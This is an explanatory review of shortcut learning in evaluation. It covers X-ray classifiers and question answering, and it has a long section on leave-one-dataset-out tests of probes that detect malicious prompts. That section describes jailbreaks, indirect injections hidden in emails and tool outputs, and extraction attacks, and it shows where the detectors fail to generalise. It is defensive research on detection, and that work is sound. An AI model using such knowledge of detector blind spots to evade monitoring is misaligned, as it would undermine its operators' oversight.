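Researchers don't know every shortcut in a set of real photographs or X-rays, so they cannot measure how often each one agrees with the label. They can look for an indirect sign by training many networks on the same data and comparing each network's accuracy on new examples from the training domains with its accuracy on the left-out domain. On many benchmarks, networks that are more accurate on the training domains are also more accurate on the left-out domain, and a plot of the two accuracies shows points close to a rising line. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line."

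The formal definition first transforms the accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. Accuracies of 50%, 84% and 98% become roughly 0, 1 and 2. The property holds if there are a slope a and a small tolerance ε such that, for every network f,

|Φ⁻¹(home accuracy of f) − a × Φ⁻¹(left-out accuracy of f)| ≤ ε.

The line rises when a is positive. If shortcuts seriously hurt performance in the left-out domain, the networks that relied on them most would tend to do better on the training domains and worse on the left-out one, so the line should not rise. Many researchers took the lines as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice.

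Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the lines instead indicate a fault in the benchmarks. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift between domains to reveal that a model relies on shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one such condition is that the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses in the left-out data, or its signal becomes weak enough compared with the noise.

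The researchers then audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. Most showed accuracy on the line, which they take to mean the datasets are unsuitable for testing robustness to shortcuts, and only a few passed. The coloured digits meet the condition by construction when the reversed domain is left out, but not when either of the others is. For future benchmarks, the researchers suggest looking for real-world events that change correlations, such as a pandemic. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) also reports that the researchers found shortcuts to be a concern in Civil Comments, a collection of two million public comments from news sites.

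The argument convincingly shows that a rising line doesn't rule out reliance on a shortcut. In the bottom row of the digits table, networks that followed colour more closely would do better on both the training domains and the left-out domain, producing a rising line while depending entirely on the shortcut. It is less certain that a missing line indicates a shortcut, because the line can also be missing when all the networks have nearly the same accuracy on the training domains, or when the left-out domain labels its images by another rule. A benchmark without accuracy on the line is therefore a better candidate for testing shortcuts, but its users still have to find out what changed between the domains.

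### Averages that hide failures

The line can also rise for a whole domain while falling for some groups of examples within it. In the MIT study *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups with a procedure they call OODSelect.

The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which left-out examples each model got right. They then used an algorithm to search for a subset of those examples, of a given size, on which the models with higher home accuracy did worse. They checked the correlation between home accuracy and accuracy on the subset using other models, to make sure the subset did not just reflect peculiarities of the models used to find it.

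The chest X-ray models were trained on four collections to detect whether an image showed any abnormality, with the Boston collection as the left-out domain. The correlation between home and left-out accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 Boston images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The table shows the largest subset for each dataset on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Left-out data | Examples | Largest such subset | Share |
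|---|---|---|---|
| Boston X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Civil Comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Three-quarters of the images can go against the overall trend if the remaining quarter outweighs them. Suppose one network is two points more accurate than another at home. In Boston, it is one point worse on the 77% of images in the subset and ten points better on the other 23%, so its overall accuracy there is still about 1.5 points higher.

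In the wildlife pictures, the subset had more animals behind obstacles or photographed in infrared, while the excluded images tended to show animals in the middle of the frame in daylight. This is consistent with models using daylight as a shortcut. In the X-rays, the models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain pleural conditions and with a widened mediastinum.

A search among so many examples could be expected to turn up a negative correlation somewhere, so the researchers ran controls. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so hard cases alone do not explain the negative one. The negative correlation also persisted, though more weakly, when the researchers found the subset with one family of networks and checked it with another.

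These controls do not rule out a difference in labelling. If Boston's radiologists counted some borderline findings as abnormal and the other hospitals did not, a network that had learned the other hospitals' rule better would get more of those images "wrong" in Boston, even without using a shortcut. Salaudeen and colleagues report that the subset differed from the full collection in sex, race and medical devices, among other things, but most of the datasets have no such records to help explain the result.

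The finding is also easy to overstate. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in Jarvis (2026), *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the best average model could be the worst one for 6–75% of the new data, but the study measured a trend across hundreds or thousands of models. A correlation of −0.60 means that models that did better on data like their training data tended to do worse on the subset. The best model need not have come last, and the loss may have been small. A hospital choosing between two networks needs to know how much worse one does, not just which one.

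Worst-group accuracy can reveal such failures when researchers know the groups in advance. OODSelect finds groups that nobody has named, but it requires hundreds of models and labels for the left-out data, so it is more useful to people who build benchmarks than to hospitals.

### The case for natural shifts

Defenders of natural benchmarks can reply that these benchmarks measure what a hospital needs to know, which is how well a classifier will do on its patients. If a clue such as the signs of a portable machine works at nearly every hospital, a test that reverses the clue would underestimate the classifier's performance. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge a version of this view, in which a correlation that holds in aggregate is not spurious.

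Where accuracy on the line holds, a developer without any data from the new domain can choose the network that is most accurate on the training domains. In DomainBed, this method worked better than leave-one-domain-out cross-validation on several datasets, and ordinary improvements such as larger networks raised accuracy on the left-out domains too.

The reply is right about average performance, provided the next domain resembles those in the benchmark. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that leave-one-domain-out cross-validation assumes the training and test domains come from a common distribution over domains. Four domains are a very small sample from such a distribution. If a shortcut reversed at one hospital in five, a benchmark of four randomly chosen hospitals would miss the reversal about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). *NICO++* (2023), a larger image benchmark, describes leaving out a single domain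 as a compromise that researchers accept because they have so few domains.

An average score also drops only slightly when the shortcut fails for some people, such as the untreated patients in the earlier chest tube example.

Benchmarks built around known shortcuts are not a ready replacement either. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another, and that some benchmarks do not measure a method's performance in any meaningful way. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem being solved. To do that, a hospital needs some idea of which clues its own images contain and how those clues relate to disease there.

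## Malicious-prompt detectors tested by leaving out each dataset in turn

Most public datasets for studying attacks on language models contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a detector trained on several of them can do well by recognising which dataset a text came from. In the image benchmark PACS, by contrast, every style of picture includes all seven kinds of object. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, measured how well such detectors do when each dataset is left out of training in turn. His study is the closest counterpart in AI evaluation to the hospital studies.

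### The task and the probe

A malicious prompt is text that tries to make a language model do something its operator or user would not want. The datasets Fomin collected cover four broad kinds. Harmful requests ask directly for dangerous help. Jailbreaks use wording meant to get round a model's safety training. Indirect injections are instructions that an attacker hides in an email, a document or a software tool's output for a model to read and obey. Extraction attacks try to make a model reveal a secret.

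A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The main detector in the study is a linear probe, a simple formula that reads these numbers without changing the model. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the probe uses the 4,096 activations in the last of 32 layers at the end of the user's message. It multiplies each activation h by a learned weight w, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

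P(malicious) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The 18 datasets hold about 105,000 prompts, of which 47% are malicious. Two of them, Mosscap and Gandalf, consist of extraction attacks, and every prompt in both comes with the same instruction for the model to protect a secret password. Fomin merged the two for LODO because leaving out only one would have kept that instruction in the training data. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six are wholly malicious, five are wholly harmless and six are mixed.

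The password instruction works like the metal token in the corner of a hospital's X-rays. It identifies the dataset, and because no harmless prompt in Mosscap or Gandalf comes with it, it also reveals the label.

### What a dataset's name is worth

The counts below follow from the published sizes and percentages.

| Dataset | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Six wholly malicious datasets | 23,120 | 0 |
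| BIPIA | 14,295 | 705 |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 210 |
| Jayavibhav | 4,970 | 5,030 |
| Qualifire | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Deepset | 203 | 343 |
| SafeGuard | 2,496 | 5,740 |
| Five wholly harmless datasets | 0 | 40,922 |

Dataset and label are completely confounded among the eleven single-class datasets, so the dataset's name alone would give an AUC of 1.0 by the site-only formula. Ranking every prompt in all 17 datasets by its dataset's share of malicious prompts gives an AUC of 0.974. The same calculation gave about 0.86 for the two hospital systems in the pneumonia study.

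In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, an internal test, the probe's AUC was 0.996. This is above the 0.974 possible from recognising datasets alone, so the probe must also have separated some malicious prompts from harmless ones within the mixed datasets or between them. But 0.996 is weak evidence of skill, because a detector that ignored the content of the attacks could already get close to a perfect score.

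### Scores with each dataset left out

With LODO, the probe's AUC on Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0.912. Fomin repeated the comparison on three other open models.

| Model | Cross-validation AUC | LODO AUC | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUCs in the bottom row actually differ by 16.9 points.) A partial test on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B gave a LODO AUC of 0.910, so a bigger model did not help much. Replacing the linear probe with a more flexible one, a small neural network, lowered the LODO AUC on Llama-3.1-8B from 0.912 to 0.841.

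The LODO scores may be slightly too high. Fomin chose which layer to read in each model by its LODO accuracy, which amounts to the test-domain validation that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rejected. About a tenth of the prompts are exact copies shared by two or more of the harmless datasets, so when one of those datasets is left out, some of its prompts remain in training. Fomin expects removing the copies to widen the gap.

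For the six datasets that came with official test sets, the table compares accuracy on new prompts from a dataset used in training with accuracy when that whole dataset is left out. The second column shows the accuracy of always guessing the dataset's more common label.

| Dataset | Name alone | Familiar dataset | Left-out dataset | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
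| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 60% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 100% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 63% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 70% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Recognising the dataset could account for the whole internal score on Mosscap and Enron (a collection of office emails), but not on Jayavibhav, which has the largest gap. Half of Jayavibhav's prompts are malicious, so recognising the dataset would give only 50% accuracy, yet the probe classified 94.5% of its new prompts correctly. When Jayavibhav was left out, the probe must have lost something that helped it tell malicious prompts from benign ones within that dataset. This may have been a wording that the dataset's compilers used only for attacks, their labelling rule, or real knowledge of attacks that the other datasets lack. The single-hospital networks in the pneumonia study also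 lost accuracy at other hospitals, even though they had no hospital shortcut to lose.

Fomin uses the mixed datasets to argue that single-class data did not create the gap. He reports an average gap of 41.1 points for the six mixed datasets and 12.5 points without BIPIA, which is 95% malicious. He does not name the metric, but the 41.1 points cannot be the main probe's loss of accuracy. That probe classified at least 63% of each mixed dataset correctly when the dataset was left out of training, so its accuracy could have fallen by at most 37 points. The separate gaps for Jayavibhav and Qualifire are better evidence for his argument.

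### Left-out datasets with only one label

AUC cannot be calculated for a single-class dataset alone, because it has no pairs of malicious and harmless prompts to rank. For these datasets, Fomin reports accuracy at a fixed cut-off of 0.5. This is the share of attacks the probe caught if the dataset is all malicious, or the share of prompts it correctly cleared if the dataset is all harmless.

These figures can be misleading. The probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, where an attacker's instruction arrives in the output of a software tool. But InjecAgent has no harmless conversations, so a probe that flagged every conversation involving a tool would have scored just as well. The same method caught none of the attacks on Qwen-3.5-2B, and on the 70-billion-parameter Llama it caught 28.7% at one layer and 64.8% at another. Such large differences suggest the probes reacted to the conversation's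 overall format.

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), a later study from the same company, supports this suspicion. It applied LODO to 29 datasets, including two collections of harmless conversations in which a model uses tools. When APIGen-MT was left out, all five kinds of probe wrongly flagged at least 97% of it. When xLAM was left out, a linear probe wrongly flagged 93% of it, while two other designs flagged less than 1%. The training data included thousands of tool conversations with attacks in them, so the probes may have learned to associate tools with attacks. The linear probe also caught 100% of InjecAgent, but this is much less impressive given how many harmless tool conversations it flagged.

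### Pooling the rounds of LODO

Most of the 17 left-out datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so they can't each be given an AUC. Fomin instead pooled the left-out scores from every round and calculated a single AUC across all 105,000 prompts. The probe in each round could not learn how common attacks were in the dataset it was tested on, which removes the direct benefit of recognising a dataset. But in only about 2% of the pairs that the AUC compares do the attack and the benign prompt come from the same dataset. If a probe that ranked prompts perfectly within every mixed dataset began to guess within them instead, its pooled AUC would fall by just one point.

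The other 98% of pairs measure both detection skill and differences between datasets. For example, two datasets might contain attacks hidden in emails and two might contain harmless school questions. The probe can still learn that emails are malicious when either email dataset is left out, because the other remains in the training data. It could then reach a pooled LODO AUC of 1.0 without having to distinguish an attack from an ordinary email.

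Pooling can also hide how well the probes work. Each round trains a new probe, and a score of 0.6 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. Suppose two left-out datasets are the same size, half the prompts in each are malicious, and all the prompts get the following scores.

| | Malicious prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset C | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Dataset D | 0.5 | 0.2 |

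The AUC is 1.0 within each dataset. In the pooled ranking, D's malicious prompts fall below C's harmless ones, so a quarter of the malicious-harmless pairs are in the wrong order and the AUC is 0.75.

David and colleagues found this effect in their data. Only seven of their 29 datasets contained both labels. A probe that weighs all the tokens in a message had an average AUC of 0.918 within those seven datasets, but an AUC of 0.810 when the same prompts were pooled. For a small neural network, the figures were 0.844 and 0.747. Pooling lowered the score in both cases, whereas it usually raised the score in the hospital studies.

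Leaving out a dataset also changes the share of malicious prompts in the training data, which can lower a pooled score further. Leaving out BIPIA reduces that share to 39%, while leaving out a large harmless dataset such as Dolly raises it to 52%. A classifier that is unsure tends to predict the average of its training labels, so malicious prompts would get lower scores just because their own dataset was missing. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) demonstrated this effect in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, using random data and labels, for which a fair test should give an AUC of 0.5. When they left out one example at a time, logistic regression, which Fomin's probe also uses, had an average AUC of 0.23. Fomin weighted the two classes equally in training, which should remove most of this bias, though the mix of prompts within each class still changed from round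 to round.

Both scores behind the pooled gap of 8.4 points come from a ranking over all the datasets. Unlike the gaps in the hospital comparisons, this one therefore cannot result from switching between a pooled and a within-site AUC. However, the AUCs inside the six mixed datasets are easier to interpret as estimates of skill. These AUCs ranged from 0.655 for BIPIA to 0.994 for SafeGuard when each dataset was left out.

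The published 95% interval for the pooled AUC is only 0.911 to 0.915, because it treats the prompts as independent draws and the choice of datasets as fixed. Performance on a new dataset is far more uncertain, since accuracy on the left-out datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%.

### Dataset signatures and coefficient retention

Fomin checked whether the activations contained a dataset signature by training a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets each prompt came from. The classifier was correct for 89.1% of prompts, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

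Its accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers hope that each number, or feature, responds to a single recognisable concept. Fomin's list had 131,072 features, which he used to look for the shortcuts.

His measure, coefficient retention, tracks how much a feature's weight in the probe depends on any one dataset. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j when the probe trains on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is left out. Then

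rⱼ = the smallest value of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ over all datasets i.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the data, 1.9 without dataset A, 1.7 without B and 0.3 without C. Its retention is 0.3/2.0, or 0.15. If the weight without C were −0.4 instead, the retention would be −0.2, meaning the feature counts as a sign of attack only when C is included.

Fomin flags a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, this rule flagged 14 (28%) on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On the Llama model, it was 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. With the cut-off at 0.5, it ranged from 25% of the top 20 features to 43% of the top 200.

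Eight of the 14 flagged features responded about as often to harmless prompts as to malicious ones, so a simple check might have cast doubt on them. The other six responded at least 1.5 times as often to malicious prompts as to harmless ones and would have looked like good signs of an attack. One of these six kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out.

However, low retention does not prove that a feature is a shortcut. If dataset C in the example were the only one with extraction attacks, a feature that correctly responded to requests for secrets would also lose its weight when C was left out. This may have happened with Mosscap, which supplies nearly all of the extraction prompts and accounts for more of the flagged features than any other dataset. The flagged features also responded less evenly to attacks from different datasets, but we would expect that of both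 shortcuts and real signs of a rare attack.

Fomin also tested whether the flagged features mattered by removing all of them on Llama-3.1-8B. The average AUC inside the mixed datasets barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866. He therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap, and suggests that other features carry the same information and replace them. That is plausible with 131,072 features, but the AUC would also have barely changed if the flagged features had never contributed much.

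### Seven corrections that failed

Fomin tried seven ways to make the probes depend less on particular datasets. The changes below are in percentage points of LODO accuracy, which was 81.8% for the uncorrected Llama probe.

| Correction | Change |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
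| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with a milder weighting | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance the two classes, within datasets or overall | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Set the flagged features to zero (on Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

The first method was unstable. It gained 13 points on BIPIA but lost 9 on Mosscap, and he found no settings that reliably helped. The failure of the reweighting methods is less surprising, because giving a dataset more weight does not change the link between its name and its label, and no weighting can balance a dataset that has only one class.

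The second method is the most informative. Removing 16 randomly chosen directions barely changed the accuracy (−0.02 points), so the 1.75-point loss came from removing information about the datasets in particular. The effects on single datasets were much larger. Detection rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of attacks in emails, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Fomin concludes that the signs of a dataset and the signs of an attack partly overlap in the activations. Some overlap is almost unavoidable because eleven of the training datasets contain only one class. DeGrave and colleagues predicted this difficulty for the COVID-19 X-rays.

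David and colleagues had more success with a change not designed to remove dataset signatures. They added a short, fixed piece of text after the user's message and read the activations at the end of that text, which raised a linear probe's LODO accuracy from 77.5% to 81.5%. This only brought it level with the better probes in their study. At a cut-off that allowed 1% false alarms in each of the seven mixed datasets, it caught 47.2% of attacks, up from 38.9%. A linear probe in ordinary cross-validation had caught 97.4% at the same false-alarm rate, so the practical loss was much greater than one would expect from the AUCs.

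### New attacks, unfamiliar formats and different labels

A left-out dataset can bring new kinds of attack, a new format and a new labelling rule at once. The two measured scores cannot separate the effects of these changes, just as they could not separate the effects of scanner, patients and labels at a new hospital. Fomin tested the first explanation, new kinds of attack, by leaving out whole categories of data. If the probe fails on a left-out dataset because its kind of attack is new, then training on other datasets in the same category should help a lot, and removing them too should lower the score much further.

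| Category left out | Accuracy with one dataset left out | Accuracy with the whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (2 datasets) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks (2 datasets) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections (3 datasets) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts (5 datasets) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The pooled AUC fell by another 2.8 points. The extra drop was large for harmful requests, whose two datasets closely resemble each other, and training on one evidently helped the probe with the other. There was almost no extra drop for indirect injections. The probe already did badly on a left-out indirect-injection dataset when two others with the same general kind of attack remained in training, so a missing category cannot be the main reason for its poor performance. But the categories are broad, and an attack in a table of figures may have little in common with one in a tool's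 output. The jailbreak row is a weak test because several of the mixed datasets also contain jailbreaks.

The bottom row favors the probe. With all five harmless datasets left out of training, it could not learn that text in the style of Enron or Dolly is safe, yet it still classified 90.5% of their prompts as harmless. It must have relied on something that also marks harmless prompts in the mixed datasets, though this could be as simple as the prompt being a plain question without elaborate framing.

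*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), a study of fifteen published detectors, compares new attacks and new formats more directly. Liu examined PIGuard, whose publicly released training data included 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA. At a cut-off with 1% false alarms, PIGuard caught 97.9% of BIPIA's attacks, and 95.1% when Liu kept only attacks whose wording did not appear in the training data. PIGuard therefore caught most new attacks in a familiar setting, but it caught 2.1% of attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of assistants that use software tools.

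PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short standalone prompts. Liu inserted all 62 into the tool outputs of another benchmark, τ-bench. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing an instruction it had trained on and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine. Training on an instruction gave no visible advantage when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Nine instructions are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and PIGuard classifies the text itself instead of another model's activations. Still, the experiment varies whether PIGuard had trained on the instruction while holding the format fixed, which LODO does not do.

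The best detector on both AgentDojo and τ-bench, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 100% in τ-bench, but only 37.7% in BIPIA. It had been trained on other documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, and Liu found no exact copies of the attacks in any of these benchmarks when searching its public attack sources. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. This suggests a failure more like that of a hospital classifier given unfamiliar images than that of one that has lost a shortcut, although a detector that treats a format as a sign of attack would produce some of the same results.

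The labelling rules are harder to rule out, because whether text is malicious can depend on where it appears. A request for a poem is harmless when a user types it, but counts as an attack when a stranger plants it in an email the model was supposed to summarise. Liu found that attacks of this kind, which tell the model to do an unrelated but innocent task, were the hardest to detect. Apart from PIGuard, no detector caught more than 39% of them on BIPIA. Fomin combined datasets that define an attack in different ways and did not relabel them under one rule, so some of the errors on left-out datasets may come from these differences in definition.

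### Results from other teams

Two academic and industry teams without links to Zenity have found similar gaps with different data. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) tested probes for unsafe prompts on nine models, leaving out each of seven safety benchmarks in turn. The AUC of the best single-layer probe fell from 0.941 to 0.842. Part of that fall may come from a change of metric, because the first figure pools all seven benchmarks and the second averages the separate AUCs for each left-out benchmark.

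Sim and Park also tried a simpler probe, which uses only the difference between the average activations of safe and unsafe prompts and combines the results from all layers. It was worse on familiar benchmarks, with an AUC of 0.911, but fell only to 0.889 on left-out ones. This may be because an optimised probe exploits every difference in its training data, including differences between sources. But Fomin's own version of a method based on class averages did worse than the ordinary probe, with a LODO accuracy of 76.0% compared with 81.8%.

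*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that judge whether a text breaks a rule or is unsafe. It used eleven datasets, each with equal numbers of positives and negatives, so knowing which dataset a text came from did not help predict its label. Probes built from a dataset's own examples had an average AUC of 0.849 on new examples from that dataset, compared with 0.728 for probes built from the other ten datasets.

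This gap of 0.121 is larger than the 0.084 for Llama-3.1-8B, even though no dataset-identity shortcut could have raised the internal score. Gaps of this size can therefore arise from differences between datasets alone. The losses also varied widely, as the probe lost nothing on a set of medical questions (0.916 and 0.917) but most of its skill on a set of legal ones (0.777 and 0.549).

When Sadhu and colleagues left out all the safety datasets or all the compliance datasets together, the AUC on the omitted group was about 0.5. A model that only counts words had the same average as the probe, 0.728. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simple methods based on short word sequences detected malicious prompts about as well as probes did.

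*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a company's report on its own product, is much weaker support. It uses leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation across 16 benchmarks to check a detector it treats as a black box. The detector scored far below its average on one left-out benchmark, which was built around role-play. The report's main measure, the F1 score, combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Attacks are so common in the data that a detector flagging every prompt would have an F1 score of 84%.

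### Prompt datasets beside hospitals

The pneumonia study and Fomin's study have the same basic design, but they measured different things.

| | Pneumonia X-rays | Malicious prompts (Llama-3.1-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Sources in the pooled data | 2 hospital systems | 17 datasets |
| Sources with only one label | None | 11 |
| AUC from the source alone | 0.861 | 0.974 |
| Pooled internal AUC | 0.931 | 0.996 |
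| AUC inside familiar sources | 0.733 and 0.805 | Not reported |
| AUC on left-out sources | 0.815 (one hospital system) | 0.912 (pooled), 0.655–0.994 (inside mixed datasets) |
| Accuracy in naming the source | Over 99.9% for both training hospitals | 89.1% or 96.6% |
| Experiment that changed only prevalence | Yes | No |

In both cases the source is easy to recognise and closely linked to the label, so a classifier can use it as a shortcut and the internal score is a poor measure of skill. The link is stronger in the prompt data, which in this respect resemble the COVID-19 image sets more than the pneumonia data. Hospitals nearly always have patients with and without a disease, while a researcher who collects jailbreaks has no particular reason to collect harmless prompts in the same style.

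The evidence that the shortcut inflated the score is much stronger for pneumonia classifiers than for malicious-prompt detectors. The scores that Zech and colleagues published for each training hospital are enough to rebuild their pooled AUC, and their artificial cohorts isolated the effect of prevalence. Fomin found a large gap on several models, but neither removing the flagged features nor removing the directions that identify a dataset eliminated it.

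The left-out scores also measure different things. A hospital left out of training is a place where doctors might use the classifier, while people will run a detector on BIPIA only to test it. The messages that reach a company's AI system may not resemble any public dataset. Fomin notes that LODO will underestimate the loss in real use if the datasets were constructed in the same way, and may be wrong in either direction if they do not represent real traffic.

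The decisive experiment from the pneumonia study could be repeated with four of Fomin's mixed datasets (Jayavibhav, Qualifire, Deepset and SafeGuard). Between 30% and 50% of the prompts in each are malicious, so predicting from the dataset's name alone gives an AUC of only 0.59. Researchers could lower that to 0.5 by discarding prompts until every dataset had the same malicious share. They could then skew the shares in steps, train a new probe each time, and compare its AUC on familiar and left-out datasets, both within each dataset and pooled across them. If the gap in pooled AUC grew with the skew, recognition of the dataset would be inflating the score on familiar datasets. Any gap that remained with equal shares would have to come from something else, such as unfamiliar formats, new attacks, different labels or shortcuts within a dataset.

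## Held-out datasets that share the training data's shortcuts

The probes for malicious prompts lost much of their accuracy on some left-out datasets, and the loss was hard to explain. A stable score can also mislead. If the same shortcut works on both the training data and the left-out dataset, a model can keep its score without having learned the task, and no drop in accuracy will reveal the problem. For example, signs that an image came from a portable X-ray machine may predict disease at both hospitals.

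Question answering is a good place to study this because researchers have documented many of the shortcuts that models use there. In extractive question answering, a model receives a passage and a question and must pick out the words in the passage that answer the question. Researchers commonly train these models on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and test them on other question-answering datasets.

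### Splitting a test set to measure reliance

In SQuAD, the answer is often close to a word that also appears in the question. Given the sentence "The bridge, which replaced a ferry that sank in 1902, opened after long delays in 1911," a model asked when the bridge opened will wrongly answer 1902 if it picks the date nearest to "opened." The same rule gives the right answer for most simpler sentences.

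In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) measure how much a model relies on a shortcut by dividing a test set into questions where the shortcut works and questions where it does not.

| | Questions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer close to a question word | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| Answer farther away | 400 | 300 | 75% |
| All | 1,000 | 840 | 84% |

The difference is 15 points, but part of it could be luck. The researchers therefore draw 100 random samples of 800 questions from each group and subtract the top of the worse group's range from the bottom of the better group's range. Here the ranges would be roughly 72–78% and 88–92%, so the measured reliance would be about 10 points. This method gives a cautious estimate, but the researchers also choose the dividing line that makes the difference largest, which raises the estimate.

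Questions in the second group may also be harder. Three people had answered each question in SQuAD's validation set, so Mikula and colleagues could split the human answers the same way. If people also score four points lower on the second group, difficulty could explain the first four points of a model's "reliance" without any shortcut. Of the seven shortcuts studied, only answer length made a considerable difference to people's scores, probably because it is harder to say exactly where a long answer begins and ends.

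A model's measured reliance can also fall because the model gets worse at the easy questions. If the model in the example scored 75% in both groups, its reliance would be zero, but it would be no better at the hard questions. Mikula and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on the worse group.

### Why the held-out gap can be zero

Suppose the model in the example is tested on a second dataset, where the answer is again close to a question word for 60% of questions. If its accuracy in each group stays the same, it scores 84% there too, and the held-out gap is zero. A model that depends far more on the shortcut, with 95% accuracy in the first group and 35% in the second, would score 71% on both datasets and also have a gap of zero.

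If nothing else changes between the datasets, then

gap = (share of questions where the shortcut works in training − the same share in the left-out set) × (accuracy where it works − accuracy where it does not).

Only the second factor describes the model. If the shortcut worked for 20% of questions in the left-out set, the gaps would be 0.4 × 15 = 6 points for the first model and 0.4 × 60 = 24 points for the second. If the shares were equal, the first factor would be zero, so the gap would be zero however much the model relied on the shortcut.

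### Ten models, ranked by outside scores and by shortcuts

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested whether outside datasets identify the models that rely least on shortcuts. They took five of the most downloaded question-answering models from the sharing site Hugging Face and trained five more themselves, all on SQuAD. They ranked the ten models by accuracy on each of five outside datasets. Separately, they ranked them by reliance on five known shortcuts, using the splitting method on SQuAD's own validation questions:

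- choosing an answer close to a word from the question
- choosing an answer that shares rare words with the question
- expecting the answer to contain some words from the question
- expecting an answer of a certain length
- choosing the first name of the right type, such as the first person mentioned when the question begins with "Who"

They compared the rankings of the ten models using Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how consistently two rankings order the 45 possible pairs. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree as often as they disagree, and −1 if they never agree. In the table, the averages and the counts of agreeing pairs are calculated from the published scores and ranks. The last column gives the average drop in accuracy when the shortcuts fail, for a model trained on that dataset instead of SQuAD.

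| Dataset | Average accuracy | Rank correlation with low reliance | Pairs in the same order | Reliance after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 43% | 0.81 | 40 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 31% | 0.76 | 39 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 44% | 0.75 | 38 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (internal test) | 86% | 0.70 | 37 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 23% | 0.25 | 27 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 58% | 0.09 | 24 | 3.2% |

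NaturalQuestions had the smallest held-out gap and was the least useful for detecting reliance on shortcuts. Using its scores to pick the more robust model in each pair would have been barely more accurate than chance, and much less accurate than using the ordinary internal score. Models that did better on NaturalQuestions tended to rely more on answer length, with a correlation of −0.47.

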